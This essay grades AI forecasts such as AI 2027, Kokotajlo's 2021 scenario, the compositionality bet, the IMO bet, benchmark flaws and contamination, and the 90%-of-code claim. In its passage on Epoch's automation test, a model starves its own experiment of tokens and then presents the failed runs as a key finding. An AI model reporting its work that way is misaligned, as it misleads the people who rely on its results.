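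One of the parallels FutureSearch draws between the story and real events shows why scenarios are hard to score. In the story's version of 2027, OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety. In February 2026, the US government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge later blocked the decision. Both events involve politics turning against AI safety, but someone who had bet on the fictional event would not have won.

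A commenter on Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 is two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden break after that. Accuracy in the first is only weak evidence for the second. The same is true of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness", whose claims about an intelligence explosion and superintelligence are still pending in a scorecard also called *Situational Awareness* (2026).

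### "What 2026 Looks Like"

The predictions in Kokotajlo's earlier story have had more time to come true or fail. He wrote it in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT's release, and the last year it covers is now ending.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions from its first three years:

| Year | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
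| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

More than half of the predictions were entirely correct, although the share fell from 78% in 2022 to 44% in 2024. The grader spent about an hour on the verdicts, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland. Some predictions, such as "the hype is building", were also hard to get wrong.

Kokotajlo's technical predictions were the most impressive. He expected developers to stop relying on ever-larger models by 2025 and instead have models run for longer, write notes to themselves and work in groups he called bureaucracies. Reasoning models and teams of agents are close to this description. For 2026, he predicted that the age of the AI assistant would arrive, with hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots. More than a billion people now use AI, and agents do far more professional work than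 most people expected in 2021.

He was wrong about how some of this would happen. He expected developers to create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research. The assistants in his scenario also play video games with their users, which turned out to be expensive to provide and not very profitable.

The social predictions were less accurate. Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological zones by 2026, and told Collier that he had basically got this wrong. He also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, which they didn't. He predicted that there would be no self-driving cars in 2026. Whether that is correct depends on whether robotaxis count, since they already provided a small share of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024.

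*Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says of Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast that "He got it all right", then lists several misses. Alexander co-wrote AI 2027. A more cautious verdict is that Kokotajlo foresaw the main sequence of technical steps, from text predictors to chatbots to agents, and got the timing of most of them about right, which is still remarkable for 2021.

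It is harder to say how much of the story's success was due to skill. People still discuss it partly because it did well, and have forgotten many others. In *What 2026 looks like (Daniel’s median future)*, Kokotajlo challenged future critics to produce an equally detailed story of their own from 2021. That is a fair answer to people who find mistakes in hindsight, but without a collection of such stories, nobody can tell how often one would do this well by luck.

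### A bet on five pictures

In June 2022, when prompted for an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2 often put the lipstick on the astronaut. It could draw each thing in the prompt but not combine them correctly. To compose a scene, a model has to track which property belongs to which object and how the objects relate, which it can't do if it treats the prompt as a loose list of words.

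Scott Alexander thought that ordinary progress would soon fix this. A reader called Vitor thought it would take a real internal model of the world, and the two bet $100. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, they would ask the best available model for ten images of each of these scenes:

- **Stained glass:** a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth.
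- **Oil painting:** a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat.
- **Digital art:** a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail.
- **3D render:** an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick.
- **Pixel art:** a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

Alexander would win if at least one image was correct "in every particular" for at least three of the five scenes. The writer Gwern would settle any dispute.

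| Date | Model | Scenes passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to outside raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 according to outside raters |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 according to Alexander |

The dispute began in September 2022, when Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* claimed victory with images from Imagen. Google didn't let Imagen draw people, so Alexander had replaced them with robots in the prompts. He counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct, and accepted one robot as a farmer partly because it wore a hat.

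The data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten raters to judge the images, and only the cat clearly passed. The raters split five to five on the best llama, because some thought the object on its rear was a globe instead of a bell. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. When Surge AI asked people to guess the prompts from the images alone, nobody in the published examples mentioned a cathedral or lipstick. After these results, Alexander withdrew the claim and waited. Knowing the prompt had probably helped him see things that weren't clearly there.

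In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 other forecasters predicted whether a model would satisfy the bet's judge, Surge AI founder Edwin Chen, by the end of 2023. They therefore had to predict his judgment as well as the technology. The community forecast was 90%, but DALL-E 3 passed one scene too few, which gives a Brier score of 0.81. The same forecast would have scored 0.01 if DALL-E 3 had put one llama's bell in the right place. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen remained confident that a model would win by 2025.

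Chen was right. On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o produced all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole image had a yellow tint.

The bet's terms were easy to meet. A model that drew each scene correctly only 20% of the time would have had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of producing at least one good image in ten, and about a 99% chance of passing three or more scenes. Even a model that was right 7% of the time would have had a slightly better than even chance of winning. GPT-4o's first-try success was much stronger evidence of ability than the bet required.

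In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had a strong claim to have won the bet but denied that AI had solved composition in general. Alexander's own test supports part of this objection. GPT-4o failed when he asked for a single picture of a fox in lipstick with a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven holding a key. By April 2026, models had improved again. The programmer Willison (2026) shared an image from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle away from a police car. One successful picture doesn't show how often the model gets such scenes right, but it is far beyond what any model could do when Alexander and Vitor made their bet.

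### A forecast about a hit song

Forecasts about generated music can have the same problem with judges. In October 2023, the State of AI team predicted that an AI-generated song would reach a major chart's top ten within a year. The grading was generous. Of the two songs the team cited, one never got that high, and the other may have charted before the prediction was made, in which case it wouldn't count.

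"AI-generated" is also unclear. A song might have a synthetic voice and human lyrics, or a melody that a person chose from a hundred generated ones. Someone betting against the team would probably have asked for a definition before putting up money, but the team had no such opponent. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) advises readers to be suspicious of the team's partial hits.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Olympiad

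The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had long disagreed about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps. In late 2021 they looked for a nearer event on which their views differed, and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

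AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which Christiano confirmed. He and Yudkowsky had both thought this unlikely, as had the participants in the 2022 tournament. Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had staked reputation, measured in bits, instead of money. Yudkowsky gained log₂(0.16 / 0.08), or one bit, because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. An observer who had trusted the two equally could now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

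One bit is very little evidence. If 16% is the right probability for such events, each bet moves the odds towards the better forecaster by only 0.05 bits on average, because most such events don't happen. It would take nearly 90 independent bets of this kind to expect odds of 20 to 1. Christiano warned against changing the weights much, since neither forecaster had thought carefully about the Olympiad.

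Even these terms left the deadline unclear. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while the later version required an AI built before the summer 2025 contest. In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the question, Christiano had to explain which deadline he meant. The gold came early enough to meet both.

The bet was also a weak test of the disagreement that had led to it. Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal would make him expect powerful AI sooner and raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from about 30% to 50%. But he thought he would learn little from it about whether trends continue smoothly in fields with heavy investment, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extend. He and Yudkowsky had looked for more direct tests of their views but could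 not agree on any that would be settled in time.

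## Whether benchmark scores can carry a forecast

Benchmark scores avoid many of the disputes that arose over these bets, because a benchmark comes with its own scoring rule and somebody usually publishes the result. But the tasks, the answer key and the test conditions can all change before a forecast resolves. Even a score that stays comparable may be a poor guide to how useful a model is at work.

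### Scores near the ceiling

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) uses MMLU to describe the usual life cycle of a benchmark. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. Progress slowed after GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. Leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and differences that small could be noise. Anyone who predicted in 2023 that the best score would soon reach 95% was bound to be wrong, however capable the models became.

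Scores on newer tests are also near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model explores unfamiliar environments. Neither test leaves much room to measure the next model's improvement.

METR's shortage of long tasks has a similar effect. Joel Becker of METR recalled that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, and told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved it to eight or 20. If the estimates double every four months, the gap between eight and 20 hours is about five months of progress. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for several weeks to attempt one.

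### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became the standard test of programming agents. Each of its 500 problems comes from an issue that the developers of an open-source Python project had already resolved. The model receives the issue's description and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. Tests that the model can't see then check whether the change solves the issue without breaking anything else. To choose the 500, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark, and rejected those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

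The people who screened the problems in SWE-bench Verified missed many faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were responsible, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

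The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the 138 problems, is that the tests require details the model had no way of knowing. One problem's tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features the description doesn't mention. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three.

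OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had been trained on test problems or their solutions. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's exact wording. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the software's developers had added this parameter around version 4.1.

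Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them. About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty, so a model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score 83.6%. Each faulty problem a model solves from memory adds 0.2 percentage points, so 31 would add 6.2.

This affects how to interpret some forecasts for 2025. The median AI Digest respondent predicted a score of 88% by the end of the year, and the best model scored 80.9%. To score 88%, a model would have to solve 440 problems, at least 22 of them faulty. The respondents were too optimistic about the score, but that doesn't show they were too optimistic about programming ability. If the best model solved no faulty problems, it solved about 97% of the sound ones. If it solved 31 faulty ones, as GPT-5.2 may have done, the figure is 89%.

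AI 2027's miss on the same benchmark is harder to excuse, since the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the ceiling. But the size of the miss depends on the starting score. AI 2027 started from 72%, while a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) said the best score was about 64% when the scenario came out. The difference is probably because OpenAI had announced o3's result but had not yet released the model. Progress was about half as fast as predicted if measured from 64%, and about a fifth as fast if measured from 72%.

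Scores can also rise because the tester changes the set-up. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, in February 2026 Epoch upgraded the software around the models, the test environments and the limits on how much text a model could process. When it retested key models, their scores improved significantly. The default chart now shows only results from the new set-up, so a forecaster who had extended the old chart in January would have had to check the prediction against scores measured differently.

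Epoch had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems contained errors, well below the 16.4% that OpenAI's review implies. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that a recent round of reviews gave three benchmarks that label, approved only one, and lacked enough information to judge four more.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is less prone to contamination because Epoch AI keeps all but 12 of its problems private, although OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Its main weakness was wrong or unclear problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark.

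An error in a problem may not cause a right answer to be marked wrong, so the effect on old scores lies between two extremes. If none of the errors affected grading, old and new scores are comparable. If all of them did, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the old version, and no model could have reached the expert panel's median forecast of 75% by 2030 or the 85% in the Metaculus question about 2025.

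The same uncertainty affects the apparent speed of progress. The best score was 40.7% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. If every error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, the best 2025 model solved 70% of the sound problems and would have scored about that on the corrected version. The rise in 2026 would then be 24 points instead of 53. The real effect is probably smaller, but the corrections may explain some of the jump that surprised the expert panel. Testing the 2025 models on the corrected version would show how much.

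The expert panel's rules give priority to the uncorrected version, but a forecast whose resolution criteria specify only "FrontierMath" became easier to fulfil in June 2026 without any improvement in AI. The computing budget can differ too. Epoch AI makes a model submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens on a problem and stops it after a million, but a company testing its own model can set other limits.

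### Linking old scores to new ones

When testers replace a benchmark, forecasters need a way to convert old scores into new ones. Costa audited how well the public record up to 12 August 2026 allows this. The audit is a single-author preprint and covers a selection of 62 models, not every release.

Costa had set out to forecast capability from training compute, but too few models had figures for both. The gap follows the divide between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download:

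| Type of model | Number | With a compute estimate | With a METR time horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

None of the closed models from 2026 has a compute estimate. A line fitted to the seven complete cases can't separate the effect of compute from that of better data, better algorithms or more reasoning at test time, because all of these improved together.

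To compare two versions of a test, Costa took models with scores on both and fitted the equation

g(new score) = α + β · g(old score) + ε

Here *g* is the scale, such as percentages or logits, and ε is the error for each model. If β is 1, the new version shifts every model's score by the same amount, α, on that scale. If β is more than 1, the new version widens the differences between models.

For seven models that METR measured with both the original and the revised task suite, β was 1.206 on a logarithmic scale (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). One doubling on the old suite therefore corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so the same models seem to improve 1.2 times as fast. METR's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 after the revision. Dividing 165 by 1.206 gives 137 days, so this difference in scale can account for most of the drop.

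The choice of scale matters more when scores have a maximum. For six models with scores on both MMLU and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, Costa found a slope (β) of 0.98 in logits, 1.31 in percentages and 1.98 in logarithms of the score. A single pattern could produce all three figures. If the new test lowered every model's logit by exactly 1, old scores of 60%, 80% and 90% would become 36%, 60% and 77%. The slope would then be 1 in logits, about 1.35 in percentages and about 1.9 in logarithms.

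The choice of scale matters most when a forecaster extrapolates beyond the existing scores. In this example, the line in logits predicts that a model scoring 99% on the old test will get 97% on the new one, while the line in percentages predicts only 87%. Costa cautions that logits aren't necessarily the correct scale just because a test has a maximum score. MMLU-Pro also changed the questions, the answer options and the amount of reasoning needed, so it may not measure exactly the same ability.

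Six or seven models are too few to settle such questions. Costa calculates that these comparisons would reliably distinguish a slope from 1 only if it differed by about 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 models. The method also treats the old scores as exact, so errors in them tend to make β too low.

Costa attributes 52 of 71 quantitative results, or 73%, to METR. METR measured 26 of the models, exactly half of 52, so Costa seems to have counted each model's 50% and 80% horizons separately, although both come from the same fitted curve. If each model is counted once, METR supplies 26 of 45 results, or 58%, which is still most of the evidence.

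The audit shows that this public record can't support a reliable formula from compute to capability, and that forecasters have to justify how they join old and new tests. It doesn't measure how accurate any forecasts were. Companies have private data on their own models, so they may be able to make links that outsiders can't.

### From scores to paid work

A forecaster who predicts a benchmark score perfectly may still be wrong about what the model can do for an employer. The Remote Labor Index tests the ability to do paid work directly, using 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. An AI agent does the same projects as human professionals, and its score is the share on which evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. In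 November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects.

Evidence that AI can't do real work goes out of date as quickly as any other result. On 8 November 2026, a reader commenting on an article by Epoch AI staff cited the 2.5% figure as proof that AI was far from ready for paid work, and Anthropic published the 41.3% figure the next day.

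In this case, general benchmarks ranked the models correctly. Mantell and Stewart report that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2026, and in Anthropic's comparison both scored about 21% on the freelance projects. Fable 5.2 scores five points higher than Astra on the index and completed nearly twice as many projects. Three models are too few to derive a formula for predicting project completion from index scores, and no one could have worked out from the index alone that the October leaders could do a fifth of the projects instead of, say, half.

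The article the reader was commenting on, *We tried to automate Epoch*, describes a stricter test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks based on Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. They graded the results as they would an employee's, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

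The failures were often errors of judgment. Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart. Hong tested six models in November, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard for an employee.

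Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing tasks that models have learned to do, the remaining tasks will always look out of reach. To estimate how much of the work AI has taken over, a forecaster should count the removed tasks too.

The 65% is also a poor measure of how close the models are to taking over a task. If work is acceptable only when it meets every criterion, the share of tasks that Epoch could hand over to them might stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, as scores on ten-step problems do.

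### Judgment without quick feedback

METR included tasks without automatic scoring in its November 2026 update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

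Slower progress would be least surprising on tasks like these, because no program can check each attempt as Lean checks a proof. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. The first result is less bad if few human designs would have satisfied the same judges, and a few tasks can't represent judgment in general. But forecasts in which AI takes over AI research need models to become good at such work, and a time horizon on automatically scored tasks is weak evidence that they will.

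Naam sees the same gap in company data. In his most striking comparison, the extrapolated time horizon was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, but that compared the best model available on 1 September with OpenAI's average internal experience. When he compared the same models, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months if horizons on internal work doubled every four months. Naam argues that OpenAI's grew much more slowly than that between June and October.

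Part of this gap may come from requests that nobody could complete, an objection Naam also discusses. If 15% of real requests are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, so the same model would score much higher on a benchmark.

Progress on tests does seem to help people with at least some research work. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study had no group without AI. Its task had an easily measured goal, so the gain may be smaller where people disagree about what a good result is.

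### Why revenue grew faster than forecast

The AI Digest respondents predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, but only about half the revenue that three leading AI companies reached. If benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is, one might instead expect forecasters who follow them closely to overestimate revenue.

An AI that can't replace an employee can still be worth a lot of money. Suppose a report takes an employee four hours to write, and an AI draft takes half an hour to check and always needs two hours of repairs. The AI fails every time by Epoch's standard, yet the employee saves an hour and a half per report. If the repairs took four hours, the employee would lose half an hour by using the draft, which may be what happened to some of the programmers in METR's 2025 trial.

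Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness too. Companies may pay for AI because they expect it to improve, and many subscribers use chatbots for things that no benchmark covers. Hong and colleagues think the economic impact of AI has grown more slowly than its test scores. Strong sales are consistent with that view, since a company can buy a lot of AI before its output rises. But the revenue figures are evidence against discounting every forecast of AI use because benchmarks make models look better than they are, since doing so would have made revenue forecasts less accurate in 2025.

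AI companies have more direct evidence about how test scores relate to useful work, but outsiders see little of it. METR's researchers had unusually deep access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it.

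## Telling a forecast from hype

Company leaders see evidence about their models that outsiders don't, so their predictions are worth taking seriously. Some caution is warranted because they also profit when investors and customers expect rapid progress. Critics often call such predictions hype, meaning claims about capability that are stronger than the evidence offered for them. Hype can still come true, so a prediction's accuracy doesn't settle whether the evidence supported it.

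### Supported claims and true claims

Forecasts can turn out right or wrong whether the evidence behind them is good or weak. OpenAI had good evidence when it predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, and it was right. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also had good evidence, but its forecast was too low. In November 2025 it extended METR's long-run trend and predicted a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours by May 2026.

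Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of breakthroughs in mathematics came true, but it probably went beyond the evidence. The public evidence at the time came mostly from problems with known answers rather than open problems, though Schmidt may have had better reasons than the public record shows. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. He gave no measure of "smarter" and cited no trend to support the guess, which did not come true. Marcus, in *Review of past predictions*, contrasted Musk's remark with his own forecasts.

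Judging forecasts only by their outcomes could be a mistake, because it would mean trusting Schmidt and ignoring the people who extended METR's trend. Forecasters can correct an evidence-based method when it fails, but a lucky guess leaves them no method to reuse.

### Who gains from which claims

Redwood Research argues that Anthropic has an incentive to make AI progress look fast and its own predictions look right. But Anthropic also wants governments to believe its warnings about risk, and exaggeration would make those warnings less credible. Redwood therefore trusts precise claims in system cards, the technical reports Anthropic publishes with new models, more than casual remarks by Anthropic's leaders.

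A company's wording can also vary between documents. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On its website, Anthropic summarised the submission as "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The summary is more confident, with "expect" in place of "could", and its dates exclude most of 2027.

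Journalists can strengthen a claim in the same way. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within a year. Fortune (2025) quoted him correctly in the article, but the photo caption said that AI *will* do so.

Researchers get attention and funding for striking results, and people who warn about AI may get a better hearing when powerful AI seems near. Redwood's analysis argues that Anthropic's date is too early, and the argument is somewhat more credible because its author puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 20%. Critics also have an audience to please. Marcus had 50,000 newsletter subscribers at the start of 2025, many of whom presumably wanted to read sceptical articles. These incentives don't show that any particular claim is false, but they are a good reason to check the original wording.

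### The prediction about 90% of code

Amodei made the prediction on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". He expected that programmers would still specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether the design was secure.

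The deadline was therefore 10 September 2025 at the latest, but Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. He was answering a question about jobs, which suggests he meant all programming. He also introduced the claim with "what we are finding", which suggests his evidence came from Anthropic.

If he meant all programming, he was far off. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) put AI's share of code at about 20% to 40% in most other businesses. After the six months ended, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F.

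Amodei defended the narrower reading in October 2025, when he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude wrote 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it did "on many teams" but not uniformly.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined this defence, partly through private conversations with Anthropic employees. It estimated that Claude wrote about half of the code that Anthropic staff merged into a shared codebase. With single-use scripts included, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

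Later claims conflicted too. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a lower figure for May 2026, with Claude writing more than 80% of merged code, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's launch in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders put the share above 90% when they included scripts and experimental code, according to The Decoder.

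In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus for its planned share sale. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that September. Anthropic didn't define "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a set of changes.

| Code counted | Around the deadline | Later |
|---|---|---|
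| All code, everywhere | Far below 90% | About 20–40% at most other businesses in January 2026 |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Over 90% by mid-2026 |
| Code "contributions" at Anthropic | No figure | Over 90% in September 2026 |

Amodei's prediction missed its deadline, except perhaps on the broadest count of Anthropic's own code. The September 2026 figure came 18 months after the talk, three times as long as he had allowed. Redwood suggests that "three to six months" implies about a 65% chance of success within six months. That would give the miss a Brier score of 0.42, which is poor but far from the worst possible score of 1. Amodei was right that AI would soon write most of the code at his own company, and a software company that planned for no change would have done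 worse than one that planned on his forecast.

But he offered little evidence. Claude's share had been in the low single digits until a few weeks earlier, and he cited no figures that pointed to 90%. The claim was hype when he made it, even though a version of it later came true.

### What a share of code can show

AI writes 90% of code when it writes nine lines for every line a person writes. That could mean engineers write a tenth as much code as before, or that they write as much as ever and AI adds nine lines of little value for each of theirs. Redwood guessed in 2025 that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive.

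Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it asked 130 research staff to compare their output using Mythos Preview with their likely output without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

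According to the prospectus, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The jump from eight to 45 may partly reflect a change of measure, from the typical engineer to the average and from merged code to "contributions". A 45-fold increase also fits poorly with Claude writing only just over 90% of the code. If people still wrote 10%, each engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024. For engineers to write no more than they did then, Claude's share would have to be about 98%. Either the share was well above 90%, or the two figures count different things.

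### Capability, reliability and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the economy gradually, distinguish between what a system can do at its best, how reliably it does so, and how widely people adopt it. Many disputes about predictions come from confusing these three things.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, citing a 17.3% rise in the number of radiologists in the United States between 2014 and 2023. The rise is good evidence that Hinton's advice was bad, but it doesn't show whether software could read scans better than radiologists by 2021, because hospitals may employ radiologists for other reasons.

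Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and the Ledger also marks this prediction as a miss. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu. Newport found no equivalent of Claude Code outside programming. But Cherny had stopped writing code by hand by late November 2025, so a programmer at Anthropic might reasonably have marked Altman's prediction as a hit.

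One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that reliability also improves quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another Claude model judged the results, and the mix of tasks may have changed, but these factors are unlikely to explain all of such a large rise. Adoption has also been faster than many people expected. Todd reports that most forecasters on the expert panel thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

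A third reply is that AI companies can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code, for example, rose from almost nothing to over 80% in about 15 months. A forecast that AI will speed up AI research therefore doesn't depend on how quickly the rest of the economy adopts new models. For forecasts about the whole economy, however, the distinction has held up well. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

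### Marcus's record

Gary Marcus dates his predictions and sorts them by confidence, which few leaders do. He published 25 for 2025, 17 of them with "high confidence", and at the end of the year he counted 16 of those 17 as correct. If "high confidence" meant 90%, he should have expected about 15 to be correct, so he looks well calibrated.

Many of these predictions were easy, though. Marcus expected copyright lawsuits to continue, AI to replace less than 10% of the workforce, and few if any radiologists to lose their jobs. The no-change baseline would have got all three right. Other predictions had no threshold. For example, he wrote that hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact) would "continue to haunt" generative AI, and a handful of embarrassing errors would be enough to count that prediction as correct.

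Marcus correctly predicted that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in 2025. This prediction was more useful, because Musk had publicly predicted nearly the opposite. Marcus's lower-confidence predictions, which are not counted in the score of 16, included some clear errors. He thought the valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose sharply.

Marcus has been least accurate about the pace of progress. Besides dismissing Schmidt's forecast about mathematics, he wrote around the end of 2025 that many would agree scaling had reached diminishing returns. In 2026 the top score on Epoch AI's index rose faster than its earlier trend. Marcus could reply that he meant the scaling of pre-training, and that reinforcement learning and better tools produced much of the gain. But a reader who took his remark as a forecast of slower progress would have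 been badly wrong.

Like Amodei, Marcus tends to describe his record generously, though he admits some mistakes. He wrote that he had been "flat out wrong" about investors' willingness to fund OpenAI, and he predicted that his forecasts for 2026 would be less accurate than those for 2025.

### Why scorecards disagree

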